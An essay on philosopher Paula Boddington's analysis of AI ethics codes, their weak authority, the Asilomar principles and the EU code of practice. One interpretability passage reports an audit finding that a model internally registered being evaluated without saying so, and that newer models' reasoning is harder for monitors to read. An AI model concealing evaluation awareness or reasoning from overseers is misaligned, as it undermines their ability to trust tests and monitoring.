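# Paula Boddington on the limits and pitfalls of ethics codes for AI

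## Boddington's work and what a code of ethics is for

Paula Boddington is a philosopher who works in applied ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with practical questions in fields such as medicine, research and technology. Since about 2015, much of her work has examined what codes of ethics for artificial intelligence (AI) are for, who should write and enforce them, and how they can fail or do damage. A code of professional ethics, such as those for doctors and engineers, is a written statement of how members of a profession should treat clients, colleagues and the public. When Boddington took up the subject, no single framework covered everyone who did AI research, as Davey noted in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington* (2017). She set out to examine how far the older professions could serve as a guide.

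### From medical ethics to AI

Boddington came to AI with a background in medical ethics. Lofthouse's profile *Rage for and against the machine* (2018) lists a first degree in philosophy and psychology from Keele, two graduate degrees in philosophy from Oxford and a master's in the legal aspects of medical practice from Cardiff. She has held posts at Bristol, Cardiff, the Australian National University and Oxford. Before the AI project she worked on ethical problems in genetics and genomics, and published *Ethical Challenges in Genomics Research* in 2012. When her *AI Ethics: A Textbook* came out in 2023, she was Associate Professor of Philosophy and Healthcare at the University of West London, in a group that studies the care of hospital patients with dementia.

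Her work on codes for AI began in Oxford's computer science department, in a project with the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and the philosopher Peter Millican. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, funded the project with donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The institute's grant record, *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research* (2023), gives the recommended amount as $125,000 and lists AI in medicine, autonomous vehicles and automated trading agents as areas for study.

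The project's aim shifted early. In the grant summary, the team proposed to start developing a code for AI research. By July 2016, Boddington was writing in a workshop paper, *The Distinctiveness of AI Ethics, and Implications for Ethical Codes*, that the project would clarify the challenges of producing such codes but would not produce one "as such". The main result was Boddington's *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a book of about 120 pages that ends with advice for people who draft codes but does not include a draft code.

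She later returned to the subject in "Normative Modes: Codes and Standards" (2020), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, edited by Markus Dubber, Frank Pasquale and Sunit Das. Its abstract describes codes as a useful part of ethics with limits and dangers, and standards as especially useful for reaching technical goals. Her chapter "What Can AI Ethics Learn from Medical Ethics, Bioethics, and Animal Ethics?" appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli. According to the editors' summary, she argues that established fields of practical ethics offer resources for AI ethics and help to show where AI is unusually difficult. The editors pair the chapter with one by the philosopher Thomas Grote, who doubts that bioethics can offer much guidance on method because he thinks ethical issues in AI have a different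 structure.

Boddington is wary of copying from medicine. In *Rocky ethical territory to traverse to reach AI code*, a short article from the end of 2017, she points to social science research, where regulators adopted a system designed for medical research. An interview study usually carries different kinds of risk from a drug trial, and she thinks the borrowed rules hampered a good deal of valid work. She therefore uses the comparison with medicine to find out what codes depend on, and leaves open how much of medicine's approach AI can use.

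### Kinds of code

People use the phrase "code of ethics" for documents with very different powers. The most general are lists of high-level principles, which are short statements of a value or aim, such as "AI should benefit as many people as possible". Of these lists, Boddington writes most about the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements that came out of a conference in California in January 2017.

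A professional code applies to the members of a particular body, which can discipline them for breaking it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for people who work in computing, has one. Research ethics rules apply to individual projects. Public research councils, for example, generally make funding conditional on following ethics protocols from planning to publication, according to the University of Oxford project site.

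A technical standard is a specification that engineers have agreed on and can follow and check. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, began work on a standard, P7000, that would set out a model process for dealing with ethical concerns while a system is still being designed. Boddington contributed to it, according to the University of Oxford's *Events and News* page for the project.

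Courts enforce the law. One of the cases in Boddington's book is *State v Loomis*, which the Wisconsin courts decided in 2016. The question was whether a judge violated the defendant's right to due process by using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, to help decide a sentence. The court found that the judge had used the program appropriately.

These forms support one another. A professional body can often amend its code faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which helps when the law lags behind technology. Courts have to spell out ideas like fairness or privacy in enough detail to settle particular disputes, and Boddington suggests that people who write codes could borrow some of that detail.

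She also distinguishes aspirational codes from operational ones and thinks both are needed. An aspirational code can identify the values that AI is most likely to put under strain and explain why. Her example is transparency, which deserves emphasis because many AI systems reach decisions in ways that people cannot readily inspect. An operational code has to give engineers specific steps. A programmer on a hiring system who reads that AI should be transparent still doesn't know whether to log every decision, publish the training data or write an explanation for each rejected applicant, and those steps differ greatly in cost and in whom they help. Boddington advises writing codes at more than one level of detail, so that engineers have both the general aim and steps they can carry out.

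Boddington finds operational codes scarcer than aspirational ones. She told Lofthouse that she much prefers concrete proposals to aspirational ones, and contrasted the "very vague and aspirational" Asilomar list with the IEEE's work on design. But a precise rule can still be a bad one. In her 2016 paper, Boddington discusses the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, which refuses military funding and will collaborate with civilian researchers only if military sources supplied no more than 15% of their funding over the previous five years. An administrator can check that figure against a set of accounts, but Boddington worries that the rule may exclude researchers who have nowhere else to get money.

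### The model of a professional code

Boddington's account of ordinary professional codes starts from what she describes as a gradient of expertise: professionals know things that their clients don't, and often have more resources too. A patient usually cannot tell whether a surgeon has recommended an operation because it will help or because it pays well, and a town council that orders a bridge cannot recheck the load calculations. This leaves clients vulnerable, since a professional can use the same advantage to help or exploit them. The code is meant to limit its misuse.

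Most of the familiar clauses follow from this. Because clients cannot easily judge competence, professionals undertake to be competent, keep their knowledge up to date and stay within their own field. They also undertake to be honest and to disclose risks, since clients cannot see all of them. A bad product may also hurt people other than clients, as when a bridge collapses on passing traffic, so codes usually add a duty to avoid harm to the public. The duty to benefit is narrower than the duty to avoid harm. A doctor owes patients better health and an engineer owes clients a sound structure, but either may also have to consider pollution. Ideally a code also sets out how to report violations, how whistleblowers are protected and what penalties follow proven misconduct.

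Boddington acknowledges a less flattering account of why professions have codes. Accreditation gives standing to those who have it and excludes those who don't, whatever their ability. A code adds to that standing, and its drafters may care about the profession's income and reputation as much as the client's safety. The two accounts are compatible, since a profession that depends on trust has a selfish reason to protect its clients. But if both are true, the existence of a code is weak evidence that it makes anyone safer.

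### What the model assumes

Such a code works only if the profession already meets several conditions. One is that people know who belongs to it. Expulsion is a serious threat to doctors because only those on an official list can practise. It is a much weaker threat where anybody may do the work.

Professionals must also have reasonable control over what they produce, since it makes little sense to hold people to a promise about results they cannot influence. Boddington told Davey that engineers have "no leeway to say, 'Oh I didn't know that was going to fall down.'" The control need not be complete. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they only partly understand, and the public accepts this because regulation is fairly robust and medical knowledge keeps growing.

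Every profession changes, but Boddington argues that a code of ethics assumes the change is slow enough for members to keep understanding and controlling their field. She treats this as a matter of degree and gives no threshold, so it is hard to tell whether a borderline case meets the condition.

Codes of ethics also rest on the assumption that the service is worth having. Medical codes include no argument that medicine is good for people, since doctors' long training and the public's regard for them already support that belief. People agree on this less than they appear to, because philosophers of medicine have never settled what health is or where disease begins. Hospitals still function without an answer, and the disagreement appears only in hard cases, such as when a treatment would lengthen a patient's life but make it worse.

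Finally, someone has to enforce the code. A professional body can impose sanctions or withdraw membership, and bad cases may lead to legal action. Much enforcement relies on soft power, meaning influence through respect, reputation and membership, without the force of law. Professionals have on the whole done well out of society, so they have a lot to lose from disgrace. Outsiders can also apply pressure. After concern that pharmaceutical companies were suppressing negative results, medical journals refused to publish clinical trials that the researchers had not registered in advance. Boddington takes this as a sign that outside pressure can raise standards, but she adds that neither status nor the threat of losing it guarantees good behaviour.

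She built this model by reasoning about how professions work, drawing most of her examples from medicine, and she says it is not a full review of professional codes. Some professions surely fit it badly, but her argument about AI depends only on the rough claim that codes in medicine and engineering get their strength from conditions like these, which AI research meets poorly or not at all.

### Better codes, and the case for caution

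Boddington wants to improve codes of ethics rather than reject them. The University of Oxford's *Downsides of codes of ethics*, a page on the project's site, describes a code as "a beginning, not an end." Boddington told Davey that codifying research ethics could help researchers see how AI fits into the wider effort to improve human life. In the last chapter of her book, she advises recruiting people with varied experience and ways of thinking, providing for revisions to the code, giving whistleblowers a procedure, and finding out what effect the code is having. She also objects to the idea that ethics is mainly about banning things, and thinks regulation should make good research easier.

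Boddington nonetheless sees many problems with codes. They can be too general to act on, and shared words like "autonomy" can hide disagreement among the people who signed up. Some important values may resist being written down at all, particularly when technology is changing how people live. Where no professional body stands behind a code, anyone who dislikes it can ignore it. The University of Oxford's *Authority of codes of ethics* page makes this point about AI in particular. Even a good code will do little for a company if its leadership and working culture undermine it, as they did at the energy company Enron. Boddington thinks codes can also do harm. They may encourage staff to treat ethics as somebody else's job, or to do only what the rules literally require, until the paperwork becomes the goal. Organisations may publish them to look virtuous or to calm the public while changing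 nothing, and a series of small revisions may end in a practice that nobody would have accepted at the start. An overly strict code may restrict responsible researchers without stopping reckless ones.

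## Why AI does not fit the model of a professional code

A doctor belongs to a recognised profession, has reasonable control over the treatment and answers to a body that can end the doctor's career. In chapter 5 of her 2017 book, Boddington argues that some or all of this is often untrue of people who develop AI, so a code for AI would have to cover more than a medical code and would be harder to enforce.

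### A field without a membership list

Many people who work in AI belong to the IEEE or a similar body, but membership is not compulsory. Building self-driving cars takes a great deal of money, but much other AI work takes far less, and a self-taught programmer or a tiny start-up with no accreditation may produce something powerful. Boddington imagines such a person working in their mother's basement, and suggests that someone reckless but well-meaning might be worse than a villain. The threat of expulsion from a professional body would not deter someone who never joined.

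People in the field also want incompatible things. Some fear that AI will escape human control and want to slow down, while others are working to bring about that kind of transformation. Any body that tried to speak for all of them would struggle to find a common position. The range of AI products also makes a shared code difficult. Older professions base their detailed rules on one kind of service, such as treating patients, but an automated trading agent and a care robot share no comparable purpose. Boddington therefore expects a general code for AI to be very broad, with separate codes for particular applications.

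### More power, less mastery

Professional codes protect people who know less than the professional and have fewer resources. In AI, the gap in resources is unusually wide, because a few companies hold so much of the money, computing capacity and personal data. Boddington cites a March 2017 letter in which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, worried about algorithms that use personal data to target political advertising. She adds that drafting a good code requires informed public debate, which social media may be making harder by sorting the public into hostile groups of like-minded people.

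The knowledge gap in AI is unusual because developers know far more about the technology than the public does, but may have little idea why a system gave a particular answer. In machine learning, programmers set up a training process that adjusts a large number of numerical values until the system performs well, rather than writing out each rule. The final values come without reasons. Boddington argues that this "black box" problem makes a system's decisions hard to predict, explain and justify. Justification matters especially to her because she regards giving reasons to the people affected as a key part of ethics.

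Developers may lose control in other ways too. Each specialist may understand one part of a system but little of the rest. Software might copy itself after release, as people have also feared genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology might do. The makers of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, might not know what it was doing or why. But Boddington thinks the worry about control also applies to far less capable systems, such as social media algorithms that may shape people's beliefs and relationships in ways that are hard to detect.

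Developers' power over other people is growing while their control over their own products weakens, which is the opposite of what Boddington would want. An ordinary code is meant to keep capable professionals from abusing an advantage. An AI developer may be able to do great damage but unable to promise to avoid it. Boddington's partial remedy, as she told Davey, is for developers who can't guarantee control to at least tell people how much they know, how much they don't and what the risks are.

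### The behaviour of machines

Ordinary professional codes deal with how professionals behave and how their products or services affect people. Boddington argues that a code for AI must also deal with how machines behave, since autonomous systems act without anyone directing each step. Her discussion of self-driving cars suggests why machine behavior deserves separate treatment, rather than being counted as another effect of a product, like the side effects of a drug.

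People usually have some sympathy for a competent driver who makes a bad choice in the second before a crash. An engineer who decided the car's response in advance can seem cold-blooded, even if the result is the same. Boddington expects people to forgive machines less readily than humans, and warns that this could delay self-driving cars even after they become safer than human drivers. The deaths they cause would be visible, but the lives they save would appear only in statistics. Whoever drafts a code has to decide how much safer than a human driver the car must be, and the usual clauses about honesty and competence don't help with that.

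A code could also tell engineers to build ethical judgement into the machine. Boddington favours engineering for safety but doubts that this further step makes sense. Engineers would need a clear statement of the goal, and even "avoid catastrophe" is hard to specify. It is unclear, for example, whether running over one baby is worse than running over six people aged 59. A machine might try to work out people's true goals, but people would still have to check its answer against their own moral judgement, so the machine couldn't replace that judgement.

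### Why soft rules lose their force

Rules without the force of law need an influential institution behind them and a reasonable consensus among the people they cover. They also need support from users and the public, which Boddington thinks is necessary even for rules backed by law. No institution covers everyone working in AI, and the field is loosely organised, with no settled way to find out whether its members agree. The public also has less reason to defer to AI experts, because they may not control what they make.

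The most promising institution in her account is the IEEE, which had more than 400,000 members when she wrote, though even at that size it has no authority over non-members. She also considers a European agency, proposed in a study for the European Parliament, that would identify dangerous robotics and AI research. It might notice threats that are hard to see from inside a single lab, and planning and pollution rules already provide this sort of outside scrutiny. Its effectiveness would depend largely on its powers and its members. Consumer groups can also give a code some authority, according to the University of Oxford project page.

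Boddington concludes that outsiders need a larger part in writing and overseeing codes for AI than they have in other fields. This follows fairly directly from the problem of control, which weakens the usual argument that a profession should be left to regulate itself because its members know what they are doing.

The argument about enforcement is the strongest part of the chapter because it relies on plain facts about who belongs to a professional body. One of its premises, that only a few companies can afford to build the most powerful systems, also gives some reason for hope, because a regulator would have only a few companies to watch. Concentration makes abuse more dangerous. But it may also make enforcement easier against large developers, though not against programmers working alone.

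### When the values themselves change

Even a powerful institution would need values stable enough to write down. In chapter 6, Boddington argues that rapid technological change can alter values, sometimes with few people noticing. Her best example is the word "parent", which hardly looks like a moral term. In the UK, reproductive technology and changing attitudes to same-sex couples have led to complex rules about who a child's parents are. By her account, a child's legal mother may neither have given birth nor provided the egg. This changes what "parent" means even for people who never use the technology, yet it seems to have caused little public discussion. As a result, an old rule protecting "parents" could now cover different people even though its wording is the same.

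Work is the example closest to AI. A job can provide company, routine, an identity and a reason to leave the house, so people can lose something even when a job is boring or dangerous and giving it to a machine seems obviously good. Boddington argues that the utilitarian reformers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who judged actions by adding up happiness, were most convincing about suffering that was obvious and avoidable. Their method is much less help when people disagree about what a benefit is and the technology is changing what they want. She doesn't think any code can say what people should live for if machines do most of the work, but the people who write one should know that others will ask.

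Professional bodies usually try to look politically neutral, but the questions AI raises about jobs, privacy and inequality are political. A body may therefore avoid some of the most important issues in its field, or present the prevailing opinion among its members as neutral ethics.

Medicine copes with some kinds of change through adaptive licensing, in which regulators release a drug earlier than usual and monitor its effects closely as patients take it. Boddington suggests that some forms of AI could have a similar system. This would help with uncertainty about facts. Monitoring can show, for example, that a care robot has reduced the time nurses spend talking to patients, but people still have to decide how much those conversations were worth.

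### Can practical wisdom replace rules?

If rules go out of date, an alternative is to train people who can manage without them. Virtue ethics is appealing for this reason, since it starts from the character of a good person. The Association of Internet Researchers has recommended that researchers develop phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, to handle cases where the right course is unclear. A researcher with this skill would know how to interpret a rule in context and when to set it aside.

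Boddington objects to citing Aristotle's remark that each subject allows only so much precision as though he accepted a range of incompatible answers. Aristotle thought that a wise person finds the right answer, but that few people have such wisdom and that it takes years to acquire. They learn it by habit from older and more virtuous people, within a stable culture, and they need to want to live well before they start. She contrasts ancient Athens, which was small and fairly stable, with AI development, which is international and changes quickly.

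Telling people to be virtuous also doesn't settle which traits count as virtues. Aristotle owned slaves, and the public life he wrote about excluded women. He based his account of the good life on what he took to be the unique function of human beings, and AI puts that uniqueness in doubt. An organisation would already need to know what wisdom in AI looks like before it could choose the wise people who would train the others.

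These objections work well against replacing codes with virtue ethics, but less well against supplementing codes with training in judgement. Somebody must interpret any written rule, and Boddington herself relies on careful discussion among people with different experience and ways of thinking. If nobody could exercise good judgement until the culture had settled, that would undermine her own recommendations too.

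### Is the black box permanent?

The contrast with medicine is more open to challenge. Research gradually fills the gaps in what doctors understand, but Boddington argues that AI systems might make decisions nobody can explain even in principle. She acknowledged in 2017 that experts disagreed about this, and that some hoped machines could explain themselves.

Work since then counts against the strongest version of the claim. A language model's working state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe these numbers in words and a second to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the second model succeeds, the description must contain much of the information. The training did not directly reward faithful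 or readable descriptions, but they became more informative as it went on. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was under evaluation but its written output didn't mention this. The researchers supported their findings with independent methods.

A full explanation of how AI models work is still a long way off. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved away from trying to fully explain their mechanisms. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text now support the company's production monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to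 be the main line of defence. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar shift at Google DeepMind in December 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals.

Meanwhile, the models keep changing. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human to read. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability researchers have better tools each year, but they also have to explain different and more capable models, whereas the human body that medical researchers study stays much the same from one decade to the next. AI decisions are partly explainable, which weakens Boddington's contrast, but it still holds to some extent because nobody knows whether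 explanation will keep up with the models.

Accountability also does not always require knowing how a system works internally. Davey describes sentencing software used in Wisconsin that weighed about 100 factors but not race itself. Journalists at ProPublica compared its predictions with outcomes and found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Developers could make the same comparison before release, and a code can require them to do so even for a system that no one can fully explain. They would then have a much weaker excuse for saying they couldn't have known about harms that show up in the statistics. Rare or novel failures are harder to catch this way.

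Medicine is also not a fully settled benchmark. Boddington notes that patients now collect data on their own illnesses and phone companies hold much of the health data that doctors once controlled. Medical professionals are losing authority too, partly because of AI.

### Building the missing profession

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, attributes much of the problem to the field's youth. In *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), he compares AI science to a "late-stage teenager" that has discovered its powers before learning to restrain them. Computer science dates only from the 1950s and 1960s, and in his view its graduates became socially powerful only in the 2000s. If he is right, AI developers could still build the norms that doctors and lawyers already have.

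Reich's main example was the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, had a nightmare about what Hitler might have done with it, and then helped bring researchers and their professional societies together. They agreed to a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a scientist later edited embryos anyway, colleagues shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations and journals refused his papers. Reich said that, in his experience, almost nobody could name an AI scientist whom colleagues had shunned for building a model. He suspected that even a model said to predict criminality from a person's face would not harm its maker's career.

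The example shows that a scientific community can agree on a limit and quickly punish a violation. But the punishment came after the experiment, and the community's disapproval was not the only sanction, since the Chinese government also imprisoned the scientist. The community's disapproval also relied on journals and conferences, which matter much less to a company engineer or a hobbyist than to an academic.

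Reich, too, would back up disapproval with formal oversight. He wants leading AI scientists to speak up for shared norms, such as testing a model for harm to marginalised groups before release and getting consent before collecting personal data from the internet. He also calls for auditing agencies with skilled staff, impact statements like those for building projects, and review boards like those for research on human subjects. A pilot scheme at Stanford requires an ethics review for projects that seek grants from his institute, which gives the reviewers leverage because researchers need the money. Company codes don't impress him because they don't stop bad practice elsewhere.

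Stanford HAI's interview offers a good argument against the view that AI will always lack a profession, but a weaker one against Boddington, who never says that building one is impossible. Several of Reich's proposals would rely on outside regulation, which suggests that he too doubts that professional norms would be enough.

### How much can AI borrow from medicine?

In her 2026 chapter, Boddington similarly argues that many ethical issues in AI also arise in other fields, but that three things can make them much harder: AI's huge scale, the lack of established professional and legal practices, and the technology's effects on people's capacity to decide and act for themselves. Thomas Grote goes further in the companion chapter. Many bioethicists judge cases by a few general principles, usually respect for autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. Grote considers this approach largely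 useless for AI because the problems are fundamentally different.

A surgeon can respect a patient's autonomy by explaining an operation and asking for consent, which the patient may refuse. A company that trains a hiring system never meets most of the applicants, who may not know the system exists. Boddington holds that autonomy still matters here, but that the profession and the law have yet to develop a practice that serves the same purpose as the consent form. For Grote, however, the principle itself gives little guidance, and better institutions would not change that.

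The hiring case seems to support Boddington, since the idea of autonomy is what makes the applicants' position look objectionable. But it also supports part of Grote's complaint, because the idea doesn't tell the company what to build. Reich shares some of this caution and doubts that anyone can apply medicine's norms to AI wholesale. He mostly wants to borrow medicine's system of review boards and outside approval, and the AI field could adopt much of that even if Grote is right about the principles.

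## What published AI principles leave undecided

A company that accepts the principle of autonomy still has to decide what its hiring system will do for applicants. Boddington finds similar gaps in published principles for AI. Two of her general claims help to explain them: some important values are hard to put into words, and easily stated ones, such as "benefit for all", have no effect until somebody turns them into concrete steps.

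### Values that resist being written down

Anyone who drafts a code assumes that people can state their values clearly enough for others to act on them. According to the University of Oxford project page, this assumption can be challenged, but putting values into words is still well worth the effort.

A hospital example in Boddington's book helps explain the difficulty, though she uses it mainly to show how complicated workplaces are. A robot that helps patients use the toilet may spare them embarrassment, but one that feeds them may deprive them of a conversation and deprive staff of a chance to learn how the patients are doing. Health care assistants often know the most about this, but their low status can keep them out of ward meetings.

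The claim that some values can't be written down is hard to test, because describing a convincing example puts part of the value into words. The hospital case supports a more modest claim, that a code may omit a value because nobody can express it or because the drafters never asked the people who could. Wider consultation would solve only the second problem.

### How the Asilomar principles won 90% support

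The Future of Life Institute, which also funded Boddington's project, organised the conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected opinions from existing reports on AI, looked for overlaps and reduced them to a list of principles. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups rewrote it again, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then asked all participants about each version and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported.

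Under this rule, just over a tenth of the participants could block any wording. If a precise sentence had 80% support, drafters could try to persuade the doubters, but it would often have been easier to replace the disputed word with a vaguer one. Boddington warns that groups can reach consensus by choosing abstract words that mask their disagreements. She would have liked to know where the participants seriously disagreed, and suggests that reports with clear minority opinions can be more useful for debate.

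Boddington doesn't identify specific disagreements among the participants, but some appear in the institute's interviews with signatories. Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but was bothered by its apparent hint that superhuman AI was close, which he saw as a distraction from problems like job losses. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher at the University of Louisville, thought people should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. A research funder who consulted both men could get opposite advice about priorities.

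### Five principles under examination

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 entries, and Boddington comments on most of them in chapter 8 of her book. Part of her criticism is that many of them are hard to disagree with.

Principle 7 states that "if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Boddington likes the aim but isn't sure engineers can achieve it. The law already has ways to handle unexplained harm, such as strict liability, under which a manufacturer may owe compensation even if nobody can show what it did wrong. She would rewrite the principle so that developers make causes traceable as far as possible, with steps to assign responsibility and provide redress when the cause can't be found. She would also add a call to consider fully what counts as harm. Her version is more realistic and would help injured people more, since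 compensation would no longer depend on an explanation. But "as far as possible" gives a careless developer an excuse, and she doesn't specify who must provide redress.

Principle 11 says that AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Boddington points out that these can conflict, because cultures differ over values and some cultural values are inconsistent with some understandings of human rights. For example, a job-matching service might operate in a town where many families think married women should stay at home. The principle supports both following local custom by showing these women fewer jobs and overriding it by treating everyone equally. Boddington doesn't expect a short list to resolve this, but she teases AI professionals for not noticing the tension when their work involves removing inconsistencies from programs.

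Under Principle 13 of the Asilomar principles, the use of AI on personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty". Boddington observes that this depends entirely on what people consider unreasonable. An employer may think it reasonable to track every keystroke, and their staff may disagree. Boddington would prefer to ask openly what counts as a reasonable limit and whether AI is changing people's ideas about it. The word "reasonable" works well enough in law, where there are courts to apply it and past judgments to compare. The Asilomar principles have neither, so each company can decide for itself what the word means.

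Principle 15 says that the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly, for the benefit of all humanity. Boddington asks how this should be done and who should do it. Private companies have duties to their shareholders, and governments could be left to deal with mass redundancies and growing inequality. She thinks the related Principle 14, on benefiting and empowering as many people as possible, would be firmer if it started from what people lose. It is unclear why a software company owes benefits to everyone, but a company whose product causes people to lose income or power has a reason to prevent or make up for that loss.

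Principle 16 begins "Humans should choose", which might mean either that some human must decide to hand a task to a machine or that everyone affected should have a choice. If a hospital's managers buy a system that decides which patients to see first, they satisfy only the first reading, because the patients had no choice. Boddington expects such cases to be common, because many AI systems affect far more people than decide to use them.

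Other principles have similar problems. Under Principle 18, countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and Boddington remarks that a country could do this by letting the enemy win. Under Principle 23, superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals", but ideals held by a large minority are also widely shared, and a majority's ideals can greatly harm minorities.

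Judging the Asilomar principles as a finished code would be unfair, because their organisers wanted to start a discussion. Boddington acknowledges that the organisers described the principles as aspirational, probably incomplete and open to interpretation. But lists like this can acquire authority beyond their original purpose. *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021) reports that California's legislature passed a measure expressing support for the principles. Such a measure lets legislators endorse shared prosperity without deciding who will pay for it.

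### Advice for people who write codes

Boddington advises drafters to write codes at several levels of detail and to focus on particular kinds of AI, since a small group of users may agree on values that the whole world does not. Focusing on particular kinds has become harder because companies now sell general-purpose models that customers adapt to a huge range of tasks, so the developer can't foresee every use. Boddington anticipated part of this difficulty and suggested that developers set up ways to consult the people who later apply their technology.

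She also wants codes to deal with how an organisation divides responsibility. Principle 9 gives designers and builders some responsibility for how people use and misuse their systems. In her comments on it, she points out that people resist responsibility when it leads quickly to blame, and that research links responsibility without control to stress and poor health. A code should therefore assign each duty to somebody with the power to carry it out, who will often be a manager rather than a programmer.

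Boddington suggests that drafters turn some principles into questions. "What counts as a reasonable limit on liberty?" is a better start to a discussion than Principle 13, but it doesn't set a rule that anyone could violate. Questions work in documents meant to provoke debate, though an engineer with a deadline needs an answer, even a provisional one.

Boddington thinks the Asilomar process was too narrow. The institute's account didn't explain how it chose participants, and she estimated from the list of names that about 20% were women. The principles on research mention policymakers and several academic fields but omit the public. She would bring in lawyers, economists, social scientists, historians of ideas, people from different levels of an organisation and people with serious interests outside AI. She would avoid quotas that exist only for show.

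A Future of Life Institute profile of her project supports this with research by the economist Lu Hong and the political scientist Scott Page, who found that a diverse group can solve a problem better than a uniform group of people with higher IQs. Their result applies most directly when everyone agrees on what a good solution looks like. In ethics people often disagree about that, so the better argument for a mixed group is that its members will notice different harms.

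Any procedure for revising a code should let organisations update it in response to new facts without following every change in opinion. Boddington suggests that organisations appoint someone to keep a record of their past thinking about values, so that people who want to relax a rule have to confront the reasons for it. She admits that small organisations may not be able to afford this.

### Would better wording be enough?

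Boddington treats much of the vagueness as something careful drafters can reduce. Mittelstadt (2019) is more pessimistic in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thinks this agreement means little, partly because AI has no established profession and partly because nobody has a proven method for turning the principles into practice.

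The best argument is that support for a principle, however widespread, doesn't justify later decisions about how to apply it. Suppose everyone agrees that a hiring system should be fair. One team concludes that it should invite men and women to interviews at equal rates, and another that it should never take an applicant's sex into account. These rules can lead to different shortlists, and the agreement about fairness doesn't favour either. Each team still has to defend its rule, and then the technical requirements it chose to implement that rule.

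Developers can bring values into design by, for example, consulting the people a system will affect or adding an ethicist to the team. But Mittelstadt notes that researchers had tried these methods mostly in universities, where people are more receptive to ethical questions than in business. With these methods, it is also hard to tell how far the finished product reflects the values discussed. They cost money, and a company may drop them when they conflict with making a profit.

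Mittelstadt and Boddington agree about most of this but differ over the source of the problem. Mittelstadt argues that vague words often conceal real conflicts between developers, users and the people affected, and that these conflicts will return as soon as someone tries to be specific. Principle 13 fits his account well, since the employer and the staff want different things. Principle 16 fits Boddington's better, because a drafter could remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence, although the clearer version might not get 90% support.

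Defenders of principles can reply that principles are a useful start if standards or laws later make them specific. In *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)*, published by the innovation foundation Nesta, its former chief executive Geoff Mulgan allows that the many lists of principles may have been a necessary phase. He thinks the real work starts with particular cases, and that discussing them should lead to conditional agreements. People might accept a given use of AI under certain constraints, with oversight from a particular body, and agree in advance what would make them reconsider.

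Delacroix and Wagner also reject the idea that ethics and regulation must compete, and point to British healthcare, where each has helped to improve the other. But they complain that AI declarations, including Asilomar's, don't clearly assign responsibility to anyone. Mittelstadt could accept a role for both ethics and law, since he would count the principles as a success if they led to regulation that gave developers clear duties towards users and the people whose data they use.

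### A test from the European Union

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a good test of whether broad aims can become specific duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Its lead drafters included Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had signed the Asilomar principles and spoken in favour of shared prosperity.

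The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies can use it to show that they meet their obligations under a binding law, the EU's AI Act. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

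The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only the most advanced models, which might cause harm on a very large scale. It has the layers that Boddington recommends. It starts with broad principles, such as taking precautions when scientific data are poor, and then sets out commitments and detailed measures.

Commitment 1, for example, requires each signatory to write a framework for assessing and reducing the risks of its models, put it into practice and keep it up to date. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, an unredacted copy within five business days. It must review the framework at least once a year after release, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is failing. The review must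 record any occasions when the company didn't follow the framework, and why.

The commitment therefore names an actor, an action and deadlines, but no penalty, so any penalty has to come from the Act. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

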